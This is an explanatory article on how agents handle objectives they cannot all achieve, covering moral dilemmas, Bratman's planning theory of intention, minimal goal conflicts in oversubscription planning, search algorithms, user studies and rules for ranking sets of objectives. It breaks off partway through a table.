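# Ranking incompatible objectives when an agent cannot achieve them all

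## What makes objectives incompatible, and what does it mean to rank them?

An agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve objectives, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a piece of software. Most agents have more objectives than they can achieve. A student may want to pass three exams in a week that leaves time to revise for two. Decision theorists, logicians and philosophers of practical reason have studied what an agent in this position should do, as have computer scientists who build automated planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a desired state. The agent has to find out which of its objectives it can achieve together and then decide which to give up.

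An *objective* is a condition that the agent wants to hold, such as "the parcel is in Leeds by Friday", and it is either met or not met. An *attainable set* is a set of objectives that some available plan achieves together. An *outcome* is a complete description of how things turn out, in everything the agent cares about. For the parcel, this might include the day it arrives, any damage, the delivery cost and the sender's mood.

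### Out of reach alone, or only together

An agent may be unable to achieve an objective whatever else it gives up, or it may be able to achieve each of several objectives but not all of them together. *GROVE*, Leask's thesis on how software agents should revise their intentions, illustrates both problems with a Mars rover. On its way to collect several rock samples, the rover notices a promising new rock, drives over, and discovers that it is the tip of an enormous buried boulder. Dropping the other samples would not help, so the rover should abandon the new rock without weighing it against them. If the rock were small but the collection vessel were nearly full, the rover would have to choose, because it could take the new rock only by leaving one of the others behind.

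Only the full vessel calls for a ranking. Philosophers make the same distinction when they define a moral dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, the agent in a dilemma ought to do each of two actions, can do each, and cannot do both. Sophocles' Antigone ought to bury her brother and ought to obey the ruler, Creon, and she can do either but not both. If she were unable to do one of them, she would face an impossible demand and have no choice to make.

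An agent may also leave an objective unmet because meeting it costs more than it is worth. In *Using the Relaxed Plan Heuristic to Select Goals in Oversubscription Planning Problems*, García-Olaya, de la Rosa and Borrajo distinguish this from cases where something prevents the agent from reaching all its goals. A traveller who skips a museum only because the ticket is overpriced has no conflict between objectives in the sense used here.

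### Where conflicts come from

The simplest source of incompatibility is logical contradiction. An engineer who wants a valve to be both open and shut at noon cannot achieve both objectives, even with a bigger budget or a cleverer plan.

More often, the two conditions are logically consistent, but the timing or causal order of events prevents the agent from meeting both. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman imagines that he has to get to the airport for a Sunday evening flight. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon. He doesn't have time for both, though a later cab would let him see his friend and still catch the flight. Causal order can create a similar conflict. For example, a general who burns a bridge to stop the enemy cannot then retreat across it.

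Objectives can also conflict because they share a limited resource, which is enough for any one of them but not for all of them. Planning researchers call problems of this kind *oversubscription planning*. García-Olaya and colleagues recount that the original work was motivated by problems at NASA, where the scarce resource was a rover's battery power. Time, fuel, storage space and money produce the same kind of conflict.

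Resource conflicts can arise among three or more objectives even when no two of them conflict. Suppose a rover has to collect three rocks, but its collection vessel holds only two. Any two rocks fit, so a search that compares objectives only in pairs will miss the conflict. This is one reason why finding conflicts needs methods of its own.

### Conflict depends on circumstances

Unless objectives contradict each other logically, calling them incompatible means that the agent cannot achieve them all from its current situation with the means it has. The philosopher Ruth Marcus made a similar point about moral rules in 1980. Her definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts rules as consistent if there is at least one possible world where people could obey all of them in every situation that arose there. Consistent rules can therefore still conflict in this world. In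 an example from McConnell's *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (1988), someone who has promised to meet a student comes across an accident victim on the way. The rules "keep your promises" and "help the injured" do not contradict each other, since a person can follow both on most days.

This does not help the person at the roadside at all, as McConnell bluntly points out. His example is a criminal defence lawyer who must keep a client's disclosures confidential and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. Marcus's definition shows that the lawyer's code is coherent, because both duties can be met in a world where clients never lie under oath. That is worth knowing, but real clients sometimes do lie under oath, and the lawyer must then still decide what to do.

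It is tempting to think that there must be a contradiction somewhere all the same. Suppose a person ought to do one thing, ought to do another, and cannot do both. Those three statements do not contradict each other. One standard argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, gets a contradiction by adding two principles:

- Agglomeration: if a person ought to do each of two things, that person ought to do both.
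- "Ought" implies "can": if a person ought to do something, that person is able to do it.

Agglomeration implies that the person ought to do both things. If "ought" implies "can", the person is then able to do both, which is false by hypothesis. Philosophers who believe in genuine dilemmas have avoided this contradiction by rejecting one of the two principles. Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration, and E. J. Lemmon rejected the principle that "ought" implies "can".

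The argument does not apply to objectives, because wanting something does not imply being able to get it. An agent with incompatible objectives is therefore not confused, and it does not need to remove any of them before it starts to plan.

Sometimes an agent's own earlier choices make its objectives incompatible. Payette (2017), in *Normative Inconsistency*, describes a model by the philosopher Charles Hamblin in which the future is a branching tree of possible actions and a code of rules forbids some of the branches. A *quandary* is a point in the tree from which every available step breaks a rule. Some codes never lead to a quandary, while under others the agent can avoid one only by choosing the right path early on. A man who has promised the same evening to two friends is in a quandary that he was not in before he made the second promise. An agent that considers only which objectives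 it can meet from its present position will miss conflicts that it could still avoid.

### Wanting and intending

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, observes that he might want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, while knowing that he cannot do both. These desires are not irrational, but intending to do both, knowing this, would be.

This difference arises because people use intentions, unlike desires, to plan and coordinate. Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday books the cab, turns down Sunday invitations and tells a spouse when to be at the airport. These arrangements are wasted if the person's intentions do not fit into one plan. Bratman distinguishes two standards of consistency. Intentions are *weakly consistent* if the agent could combine them into a plan without internal contradiction, and *strongly consistent* if the agent could combine them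 into a plan that is also consistent with its beliefs. Other things equal, a rational agent's intentions should be strongly consistent. Bratman (1987) developed these ideas into a planning theory of intention, in which intentions are elements of larger, partly filled-in plans.

The standard refers to the agent's beliefs, which can be wrong. An agent that overestimates its fuel can reason flawlessly and form strongly consistent intentions that it will never carry out together.

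Trying to do something is also different from intending to do it. In one of Bratman's examples, a player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and is rewarded for hitting the target in either game. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, and they shut down if both hits are about to happen. Each target is hard to hit, so the player sensibly shoots at both. Bratman concludes that the player need not intend to hit either target, even while aiming at both, because it would be irrational to intend two hits the player knows are incompatible, and there is no reason to favor one target over the other. Pursuing incompatible objectives at the same time can thus be reasonable for a while, as long as success at each is doubtful and nothing else in the plan relies on achieving both.

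Not everyone accepts that rationality demands consistency in its own right. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, attributes the sceptical challenge to Hugh McCann, Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, who sums it up in the phrase "psychic tidiness". Bratman concedes that the usefulness of planning does not fully explain the norm's force in each particular case, so he also appeals to the conditions for self-governance. Choosing among objectives does not require settling this dispute, because an agent will carry out one course of action, and whatever it achieves by doing so is an attainable set. Software designers in the tradition that Leask works in similarly allow an agent's desires to be unrealistic or jointly unachievable, while its goals are a consistent selection from those desires.

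*Desires in Practical Reasoning* (2006) proposes choosing a plan that satisfies at least some of the agent's important ends and is inconsistent with as few desired ends as possible. Counting the losses is a start, but it treats a missed coffee and a missed wedding as equal, and most agents would want to weigh them differently.

### Preferring outcomes and ranking objectives

Decision theorists usually begin with preferences, and for a problem of this kind the things to compare are outcomes. The basic relation is "at least as good as", by the agent's own lights. The agent *prefers* one outcome to another if the first is at least as good as the second and the second is not at least as good as the first. It is *indifferent* if each is at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives two further properties that most applications assume:

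- Completeness: of any two outcomes, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

The best-known argument for transitivity is about a stamp collector who prefers red to blue, blue to green, and green to red, and who will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She starts with the red stamp. A dealer trades her the green stamp for the red one and ten cents, then the blue for the green and ten cents, then the red for the blue and ten cents. She has the red stamp again but is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. The argument assumes that she will keep paying for each swap no matter how many she has already made, but a sensible collector might stop.

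Completeness is easier to doubt. Someone who must pick one of five objects and knows her favourite doesn't need to rank the other four, and some pairs of outcomes may not be comparable at all. Whether a utility function can represent an agent's preferences as numbers is a separate question.

A *ranking* of objectives puts individual objectives in order of importance, without measuring how much more important one is than the next. It is easy to confuse with a preference between outcomes, because people say "I prefer this to that" in both cases. But exactly one outcome comes about, while several objectives can be achieved together. If an agent can get both a photograph and a soil sample, what does it mean to prefer the photograph?

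According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), the logician Georg Henrik von Wright proposed in 1963 that preferring *p* to *q* means preferring *p* without *q* to *q* without *p*, with everything else held constant. An agent with this preference would rather gain *p* alone than *q* alone if it has neither, and would rather lose *q* if it has both and must lose one. This definition bases the ranking of objectives on preferences over outcomes, but only outcomes in which the agent has exactly one of the two.

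A small example shows how many. A rover has 10 units of energy and cannot recharge. It has five tasks, listed here from most to least important.

| Task | Energy cost |
|---|---|
| E: reach the far ridge | 12 |
| A: reach the crater rim | 7 |
| B: drill a core | 4 |
| C: photograph an outcrop | 3 |
| D: relay data | 3 |

Each task is either done or not done, with no credit for half a core. The costs of separate tasks are added together, so drilling and photographing take 7 units in total, in either order. García-Olaya and colleagues point out that achieving one goal usually changes the cost of reaching the others, because the rover has moved. The example leaves this out to keep the arithmetic simple.

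The five ranked tasks can be done or not done in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. A complete preference over outcomes includes all of them, along with anything else the operators care about, such as wear on the wheels. On von Wright's reading, ranking B above C means that the operators prefer a core without a photograph to a photograph without a core, if the rover's record on the ridge, the rim and the data is the same either way. Because this reading only compares one task with another, it doesn't determine whether the crater rim is worth more than a core and a photograph together.

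A task's rank also doesn't depend on the resources it requires. The far ridge comes first because it matters most to the operators, even though it would take 12 units of energy and the battery holds only 10.

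## How can an agent find out which objectives conflict?

The operators need to know which of the 32 combinations of tasks can be achieved by some plan, because their ranking doesn't show whether the rover could reach the crater rim and still drill a core. A few small sets of tasks contain the same information, so the operators don't have to keep a list of all 32 combinations.

### Conflicts, corrections and attainable sets

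A *minimal conflict* is a set of objectives that no available plan achieves together, but that becomes attainable if the agent drops any one of them. Planning researchers call it a minimal unsolvable subset (MUS) or minimal unsolvable goal subset (MUGS). A *minimal correction* is a set of objectives that the agent can drop to make the rest attainable, where dropping only some of them would not be enough. A *maximal attainable set* is an attainable set that stops being attainable if the agent adds any other objective.

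With 10 units, the rover has three minimal conflicts:

- {E}, because the far ridge costs 12 units on its own.
- {A, B}, because the crater rim and the core cost 11 together.
- {A, C, D}, because the rim, the photograph and the data relay cost 13, while any two of them cost 10 or less.

Every other combination that exceeds the battery's capacity contains one of these three, so the operators can check any list of objectives by looking for those conflicts in it. The corrections and the maximal attainable sets correspond one to one, because each correction leaves one such set.

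| Minimal correction (give up) | Maximal attainable set (keep) |
|---|---|
| {E, A} | {B, C, D} |
| {E, B, D} | {A, C} |
| {E, B, C} | {A, D} |

Conflicts and corrections determine each other. A *hitting set* of a collection of sets contains at least one member of every set in the collection, and it is minimal if it has no members to spare. The minimal corrections are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts, for the following reason:

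1. A plan that achieves several objectives also achieves any part of them, so taking objectives away never makes an attainable set unattainable.
2. It follows that a set is unattainable exactly when it contains a minimal conflict. To find one, drop objectives from the set for as long as it stays unattainable. Once every further removal would make it attainable, what remains is a minimal conflict.
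3. Suppose the agent gives up some objectives. The rest are attainable exactly when they contain no minimal conflict, which means that the agent has given up at least one member of each. The objectives it gave up are then a hitting set.
4. A correction with nothing removed needlessly is therefore a hitting set with no members to spare.

The relation also holds in reverse. A set of objectives is unattainable exactly when no maximal attainable set contains it, so it must include at least one objective from every minimal correction. *Calculating Optimal Corrections for Unsolvable Planning Problems*, by Welt, Lodemann and colleagues, traces the idea to Raymond Reiter, who used it in 1987 to diagnose faults.

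Eifler (2025), in *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning*, computes hitting sets by adding one set at a time. For the rover, the set {E} means the operators must give up E. Adding {A, B} gives two options, {E, A} and {E, B}. The next set is {A, C, D}. The option {E, A} already hits it and stays unchanged, but {E, B} must be extended with A, C or D. Extending it with A would give {E, A, B}, which is discarded because it contains {E, A}, which is already sufficient. That leaves {E, A}, {E, B, C} and {E, B, D}.

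The relation can also be used to check a published list of conflicts. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) describe a parent who wants to go shopping (S), cook dinner (C) and take the children to a match (M), where cooking and the match each take the whole evening. They count one minimal conflict, but their formula lists two, {C} and {M}. This is a misprint, because the parent can either cook or go to the match. By their definition, the single conflict is {C, M}. Its minimal hitting sets are {C} and {M}, which they correctly give as the corrections. If {C} and {M} were the conflicts, the parent would have to give up both.

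### What one more unit of energy changes

These lists depend on the rover's situation as well as its tasks. With 11 units, the rover can both reach the crater rim and drill a core, so {A, B} is no longer a conflict. {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} become minimal conflicts instead, because the rover cannot add either the photograph or the data relay to those two tasks. The minimal conflicts are now {E}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, C, D}, and the maximal attainable sets are {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, D} and {B, C, D}.

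So the rover has more energy but also more conflicts, four instead of three. With 12 units it can reach the far ridge but do nothing else, and the count rises to seven. The count falls to zero only at 29 units, which is enough for everything. Eifler describes the same rise and fall in benchmark tasks whose goals the agent can pursue independently. As the budget grows, larger conflicts replace small ones, then merge and disappear. The number of conflicts is therefore a poor measure of how constrained an agent is.

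Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) give a similar example from delivery planning in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*. There are two trucks and three packages, and one truck has no fuel. With 13 units of fuel, the other truck can deliver any two packages but not all three. With 16 units, it can deliver all three. Eifler uses this dependence on resources to explain conflicts. In her own Mars rover example, the rover cannot both photograph an icy area and collect a rock sample with 8 units of energy. With 9 units, it can do both if it gives up several other observations. The operators then know what resolving the conflict requires and can decide whether an extra unit is worth finding.

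### Searching through sets of objectives

Simple addition settles which of the rover's combinations are attainable, but only because its task costs are fixed. In most real tasks, finding out whether a set is attainable takes a planner. Eifler and colleagues therefore search through the sets of objectives and call a planner on each set they need to test. Their upward version works like this:

1. Start with the empty set.
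2. Run a planner to find out whether any plan within the budget achieves the set.
3. If one does, form new sets by adding one more objective, and skip any that contain a set already known to be unattainable.
4. When no sets remain to test, collect the unattainable sets that have no smaller unattainable set inside them. These are the minimal conflicts.

For the rover with 10 units, this search first tests the empty set and the five single tasks. Task E fails, so the search skips every larger set that includes E. It then tests the six pairs of the other tasks, and only {A, B} fails. That leaves two triples to test, {A, C, D} and {B, C, D}, of which only {B, C, D} is attainable. The search makes 14 tests out of a possible 32.

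The downward version starts with all the objectives and removes them one at a time until it reaches attainable sets. On the rover it needs 24 tests, because most combinations are unattainable and it has to test all of those. The better direction depends on how tight the budget is. In Eifler's experiments with the tightest budget, the upward search covered no more than a third of the possible sets on average, while the downward search covered over 95% for most tasks. With the loosest budget, the downward search usually covered fewer sets than the upward search.

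Eifler and colleagues also save work by reusing information from earlier planner calls. When a planner finds a dead end, a state from which it cannot reach the goals, it can often extract a reason that rules out other states too. In the upward search these reasons always stay valid, because adding a goal cannot make a dead end solvable. In the downward search the program may have just dropped the goal that made the state a dead end, so it has to check each reason before reusing it.

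### Searching through the states once

Even so, each planner call explores much the same states as the one before, because only the goals have changed. A follow-up by Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, presents two ways to explore the states just once.

One method is to compute every state the agent can reach within its budget and store them all in a binary decision diagram, a graph that can represent a huge set of states without listing each one. A program can then test a set of objectives by checking whether any stored state satisfies all of them. It still has to go through sets of objectives, but each test is quick.

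The other method examines states one at a time and keeps a list of the largest sets of objectives achieved so far. For each state, it optimistically estimates the resources needed to achieve each remaining objective on its own. It then combines the objectives already met with those that appear achievable with the resources left. If a set on the list already contains all of these objectives, the method drops the state because it cannot lead to a new set for the list.

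Suppose the search has already found a plan for {B, C, D} and reaches a state where the rover has drilled the core and has 6 units left. The crater rim requires 7, so only the photograph and the data relay are still within reach. At best the rover achieves {B, C, D}, which is already on the list, so the search drops the state. If the rover had taken the photograph first, it would have 7 units left. The crater rim would still be within reach, and the search would have to continue. When the search ends, the list contains the maximal attainable sets, and the program derives the conflicts from them.

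The researchers tested all these methods on 1,517 tasks from the International Planning Competition, a recurring contest between planning programs. They created a shortage by limiting each plan's cost to a quarter, a half or three quarters of the lowest known cost of achieving all the goals. A method solved a task if it found every minimal conflict within 30 minutes, using no more than 4 gigabytes of memory. The last row of the table is for a planner that only had to find one plan that meets as many goals as possible, which is easier.

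| Method | Budget 25% | Budget 50% | Budget 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner call for each set (best version) | 1,026 | 714 | 580 |
| One search, stored as a decision diagram | 1,152 | 866 | 729 |
| One search through individual states | 1,189 | 917 | 745 |
| For comparison: one plan meeting the most goals | 1,088 | 828 | 705 |

The two newer methods solved more tasks than the comparison planner, although they had to find every conflict. Their lead over the original method is, if anything, understated, because when Eifler and colleagues fixed a bug in the older program and ran it again, its best totals for the two larger budgets fell to 690 and 522.

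Neither of the newer methods is better on every task. In later tests on a slightly different set of tasks, Eifler found that decision diagrams work well up to about 15 goals. Beyond that, there are too many sets of goals to go through, and searching individual states solves more tasks.

An objective can also concern how a plan unfolds. The follow-up includes a delivery task in which the user wants one package to arrive before another. This wish conflicts with the combination of two others: that the crew load the first package only once and that one truck stay off a certain road. The program translates each wish into an ordinary goal that a plan meets only if it unfolds as the user wants, then searches for conflicts as before. Eifler and colleagues report that the analysis remained reasonably effective for up to four or five such wishes at a time, and sometimes more.

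### Why the search can take so long

The number of conflicts can be an obstacle. Suppose the rover has 20 tasks that each use one unit of energy, and its battery holds nine units. It can do any nine tasks but no ten, so every set of ten is a minimal conflict, and there are 184,756 such sets. If the tasks and energy increase in the same proportion, the number of minimal conflicts grows exponentially.

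Eifler found as many as 74,613 minimal conflicts in one benchmark task from the Gripper domain, in which a robot with two hands carries balls from one room to another. This matches a task with 22 balls. Moving them all takes 65 actions: 22 pick-ups, 22 drops and 21 trips between the rooms. A budget of a quarter of that allows 16 actions, which is enough to move any five balls (15 actions) but not six (17). Any six balls therefore form a minimal conflict, and there are 74,613 ways to choose six balls from 22.

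A person would summarize the whole list by saying that the robot can move only five balls. Eifler and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in a card game task where the player can finish any two of the four suits but no more. Their program lists four conflicts, one for each set of three suits, and they leave detecting such patterns automatically to future work.

Most tasks are far less extreme. About half of those that Eifler analysed had at most six minimal conflicts. That share may be too high, though, because she could count conflicts only in tasks that one of her programs had solved, and the programs are more likely to run out of time on tasks with very many conflicts.

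The other obstacle is that proving a set of objectives unattainable is often much harder than proving it attainable. A single plan proves that the rover can do B, C and D, but proving that it cannot do both A and B means ruling out every possible sequence of actions. That search can be very large, because a task described by 40 yes-or-no facts can have more than a trillion states.

Planners can sometimes use a shortcut to detect a conflict. If even an optimistic estimate of the cost exceeds the budget, no plan exists. But no shortcut works every time. Eifler shows that deciding whether a set of goals is a minimal conflict is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly an enormous amount of time. An agent should therefore not conclude that its goals conflict just because its planner ran out of time.

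### Settling for approximate conflicts

In *Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations* (2024), Eifler, Fišer and colleagues gave up exactness to handle larger tasks. They trained a neural network on each type of task to produce a *policy*, which recommends an action in every state. They then searched only among plans that stay close to the policy. One version limits the number of times a plan may depart from the recommended action. The other allows any action that the policy rates almost as highly as the one it recommends.

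Because the search considers fewer plans, it may report that a set of objectives conflicts even though a plan further from the policy would achieve them all. It cannot make the opposite error, because it counts a set as attainable only after finding a plan that achieves it. The user can check a reported conflict by widening the search, though this takes longer.

The paper also claims that every reported conflict is part of a real one, but this isn't true in general. Suppose switching on a lamp uses no resources and conflicts with nothing, but none of the plans near the policy includes it. The search will then report the lamp as a conflict on its own. Every real conflict does contain a reported one, so an agent that trusts the reports will never attempt a set of objectives it can't achieve together, but it may give up an objective it could have achieved.

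The researchers tested this in 12 task domains, including a new one based on unloading Airbus's Beluga transport aircraft. When plans could depart from the policy up to three times, the program completed its search on at least as many tasks as the exact method in every domain. On tasks too large for the exact method, they compared the program with an ordinary search stopped after 30 minutes. In four domains, the version that counts departures found a share of attainable goal combinations more than twice as large as the ordinary search did. On small tasks, the ordinary search usually got close to the right answer sooner, so the policy seems to help mainly on tasks too large to solve exactly. Some test tasks had also been used for training, including 84% of those in one domain but none of the Beluga tasks.

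### Finding one correction without listing every conflict

An agent that only wants to know the least it must give up doesn't need the full list of conflicts. Welt and colleagues use hitting sets to find one smallest correction directly. They had a different problem in mind. Their method is for planning models that are unsolvable because somebody made a mistake, such as requiring a condition that no action can bring about. It removes variables from the description of the world until a plan exists, and it never touches the goals. But the same reasoning works for objectives, and the rover shows how:

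1. No conflicts are known yet, so start by removing nothing. All five tasks together are unattainable. Drop tasks for as long as the rest stay unattainable, beginning with the least important. D, C, B and A can all go, which leaves the conflict {E}.
2. The smallest set that hits this conflict is {E}. Without E, the other four tasks are still unattainable. Dropping D and then C leaves the conflict {A, B}.
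3. The smallest sets that hit both conflicts are {E, A} and {E, B}. Try {E, B}. The remaining tasks A, C and D are unattainable, and they form the third conflict.
4. The only set of two that hits all three conflicts is {E, A}. The remaining tasks B, C and D are attainable, so {E, A} is a smallest correction.

If the program had tried {E, A} in the third step, it would have finished without finding the conflict {A, C, D}. A correction must include at least one objective from every conflict, so it cannot be smaller than the smallest set that does this for the known conflicts. If that smallest set is itself a correction, the program can stop.

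Welt and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that tries every possible correction in order of size. On modified problems from a 2016 competition on unsolvable tasks, their method solved 329 and the simpler one solved 50. They report 475 problems in total, although their counts for the nine domains add up to 388. The simpler method was sometimes faster for very small corrections, but it stopped producing answers once a correction needed more than about 12 removals.

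For the rover, though, the smallest correction means dropping the two tasks that the operators rank highest. Whether they should prefer it to a correction that drops three tasks depends on their priorities, which a search for conflicts cannot determine.

### Do conflict explanations help people choose?

Eifler and colleagues developed their method to help people who find it hard to put their preferences into numbers in advance. The program suggests a plan, the user asks why it leaves something out, and the program uses the conflicts to answer. Suppose it suggests {B, C, D} for the rover, and an operator asks why the plan doesn't include the crater rim. The conflicts that involve the rim are {A, B} and {A, C, D}, so to reach it the rover would have to give up the core and either the photograph or the data relay.

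A program can compute such an answer without knowing all the conflicts. It makes the crater rim compulsory, which leaves 3 units of energy, and looks for conflicts among the other tasks. The program has fewer sets of tasks to search when the question is more specific.

Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, ran a small first test of whether this helps. The participants were six planning researchers from their own group who already knew the method. Each had up to ten rounds to plan deliveries that collected as many points as possible, out of a maximum of 14. Three of them could ask why a plan failed to meet a particular wish, and all three reached 9 points, after 6.3 rounds on average. Of the three who could not ask, one gave up after five rounds, and the other two used all ten and averaged 8.5 points. The results favour the explanations, but a half-point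 difference between three people and two is very weak evidence.

Eifler's thesis reports a larger study, which recruited 100 people online for each of three types of task. The participants were not planning experts, and those with access to explanations were better at identifying trade-offs than those without. This is much better evidence that the explanations are useful.

In March 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues asked whether people do better when they can discuss the conflicts in ordinary language. Their 131 participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's day from 19 activities, such as homework, tennis and cooking lunch, each worth between 1 and 3 points. They could earn a bonus for a high score. The activities had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections, too many to keep in mind. One group of 65 chose questions from a fixed menu and received standard answers. The other 66 could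 type their own questions or pick from suggested ones, and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, turned these into formal queries and put the results into everyday words. The same kind of algorithm found the conflicts for both groups.

The chat group scored 20.8 points on average and the menu group 20.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the chat group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. They also asked half as many questions, 11.4 on average compared with 22.8, though a single chat question could trigger several queries.

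In the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33, but there was no such link in the menu group. Fouilhé and colleagues see this as a sign that people benefit more from the chat when they make full use of it. Another possible explanation is that more motivated participants both asked more questions and tried harder. The study cannot show how much the explanations themselves helped, because every participant had them.

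The language model interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly, but the researchers did not measure how accurately it passed on the answers. If its summary left out a conflict, a user could choose objectives that cannot all be achieved.

Even with explanations, only 19 of the 131 participants found the best selection, which was worth 27 points. That selection leaves out six activities, including the parent's drink with friends, which was worth 3 points, the most any activity was worth.

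## Does a ranking of single objectives settle which set to keep?

With 10 units of energy, the rover's operators can choose from three maximal attainable sets: {A, C}, {A, D} and {B, C, D}. They rank E first, then A, B, C and D. We can see how much this ranking contributes by first working out what follows from the objectives alone.

### What unranked objectives imply

Suppose the operators want all five tasks done but have not said which matter more. An outcome in which an agent meets its goal can still be worse than one in which it doesn't. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) illustrates this with a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey may wait a long time for them or slip on a peel along the way. It may also win the state lottery ten years later, with or without bananas. Many outcomes with bananas are therefore worse for the monkey than many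 outcomes without them.

Their own definition compares only outcomes that differ in the goal and in nothing else. Describe each outcome by a pair (*g*, *r*), where *g* records whether the condition G holds and *r*, the *residual*, records everything else the agent cares about. G is a *goal* if, for every residual *r* that can occur both with and without it,

(G, *r*) is at least as good as (not G, *r*).

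A goal G is a *strict goal* if the agent prefers having G for at least one residual. The agent may sometimes be indifferent to whether a goal is met, but it never prefers the goal unmet.

Wellman and Doyle then work in the other direction, from a list of goals to preferences between outcomes. One outcome is *goal-preferred* to another if both have the same residual and the first meets every goal that the second meets. They prove that goals alone imply no other preferences, provided that every combination of goals and residuals is a possible outcome. If each of two outcomes meets a goal that the other misses, an agent with those goals may prefer either one.

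The rover has 11 attainable sets of tasks, counting the empty one. Eight of them are part of a larger attainable set, so the operators can discard them. For example, they can discard {A} because the rover can do {A, C}. The other three are the maximal attainable sets. None of these contains another, so the operators cannot choose between any two of them using unranked objectives alone.

In the rover example, even discarding the eight smaller sets assumes that leftover energy has no value. The set {A} leaves 3 units in the battery, while {A, C} leaves none. If the operators value a reserve, these two outcomes have different residuals, and the goals alone no longer favour {A, C}.

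### When the description decides what counts as a goal

What "everything else" means in the definition depends on how one describes outcomes. Wellman and Doyle show this with three conditions: "I am wearing a raincoat", "I am out in the rain" and "My dog has no fleas". The speaker prefers not to be in the rain and prefers a dog without fleas. The speaker would rather wear the raincoat in the rain, but not elsewhere. If one describes outcomes by these three conditions, staying out of the rain and having a flea-free dog are goals, but neither wearing the raincoat nor going without it is a goal.

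Now describe the same outcomes by four other conditions:

- I am wearing a raincoat.
- My dog has no fleas.
- I am wearing a raincoat and am not in the rain.
- I am not wearing a raincoat and am not in the rain.

This description loses no information, because the speaker is in the rain exactly when the last two conditions are both false. But outside the rain, the speaker can't put on or take off the raincoat without also changing the last two conditions. Only comparisons made in the rain hold everything else equal, and the raincoat is always better there, so wearing a raincoat is a goal under this description.

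The trick works for any condition that is good in some circumstances and bad in others. Wellman and Doyle prove that one description will make such a condition a strict goal and another will make its opposite a strict goal. But they also prove that if a condition is a goal under a description whose attributes can occur in every combination, it is a goal under all descriptions. The original three conditions about the raincoat can occur in all eight combinations, so that is the description to trust.

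An agent can also repair the goal itself. It can include the circumstances in the condition ("I am either out of the rain or wearing a raincoat"), adopt the goal only when it is raining, or replace it with the more basic goal of staying dry.

Ranking objectives can lead an agent to a bad choice when the value of one depends on another. Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson (2010), in *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back*, describe a shopper who would rather buy an outgoing and a return flight than neither, but would rather buy neither than only one. Neither ticket is a goal in Wellman and Doyle's sense, since each is good with the other and bad without it. Suppose an agent lists them as two objectives anyway, ranks the outgoing flight higher, and can afford only one. It will buy a one-way ticket, the outcome the shopper likes least. If it had listed "both tickets" and "not just one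 ticket" as the objectives, it would have bought nothing.

### What the ranking adds by itself

The sets {A, C} and {A, D} differ only in that the first includes the photograph and the second includes the data relay. On von Wright's reading, ranking the photograph higher is enough to make {A, C} better, so the operators can discard {A, D}.

That leaves {A, C} and {B, C, D}. Both include the photograph, so the choice depends on whether the crater rim is worth more than the core and the data relay together. A ranking of single tasks doesn't determine this, so two teams of operators could agree on the entire ranking and still send the rover to different places.

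The operators could supply the missing judgement directly. Bienvenu and colleagues describe *conditional importance statements*, which compare whole bundles of items with everything else held constant. The statement {A} ▷ {B, D} means that the crater rim matters more than the core and the relay together. Adding the photograph to both sides puts {A, C} above {B, C, D}, which settles the choice between those sets. The opposite statement, {B, D} ▷ {A}, would reverse that choice and fits the ranking equally well.

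One such statement is enough for the rover, but with 20 objectives there are more than a million possible sets, and few people would want to go through even the relevant ones. A rule that turns any ranking of single objectives into a ranking of sets avoids this work.

### Four rules for using a ranking

*A Rank Based Description Language for Qualitative Preferences* (Brewka, 2004) describes four such rules. Each objective has a numerical rank, with higher numbers for more important objectives. Several objectives may share a rank. The numbers only record the order, so ranks of 4, 3, 2 and 1 mean the same as 100, 7, 2 and 1.

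Let S and T be two sets of objectives that the agent could achieve. Write S<sub>n</sub> for the objectives of rank *n* in S, and |S<sub>n</sub>| for how many there are. The rules are:

- Best objective met (Brewka's symbol is ⊤): S is at least as good as T if the highest rank among the objectives in S is at least as high as the highest rank among those in T.
- Worst objective missed (κ): S is at least as good as T if the highest rank among the objectives missing from S is no higher than the highest rank among those missing from T.
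- Inclusion by rank (⊆): go down from the top to the first rank *n* where S<sub>n</sub> and T<sub>n</sub> differ. S is better if S<sub>n</sub> contains everything in T<sub>n</sub> and something more. If each contains an objective that the other lacks, S and T are incomparable.
- Number met by rank (#): go down from the top to the first rank *n* where |S<sub>n</sub>| and |T<sub>n</sub>| differ. S is better if |S<sub>n</sub>| is larger.

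Under every rule except inclusion, either one of any two sets is better or the two are tied. Bienvenu and colleagues call the worst-missed rule "best-out", inclusion "discrimin" and counting "leximin", and they give the most important objectives the lowest number.

The table below applies the rules to the rover, leaving out the unattainable ridge for now. The middle column uses the operators' ranking. The last column shows the results if they treat the rim and the core as equally important, and likewise the photograph and the relay.

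| Rule | A, then B, then C, then D | A and B, then C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Best objective met | {A, C} and {A, D} tie | all three tie |
| Worst objective missed | {A, C} and {A, D} tie | all three tie |
| Inclusion by rank | {A, C} | all three incomparable |
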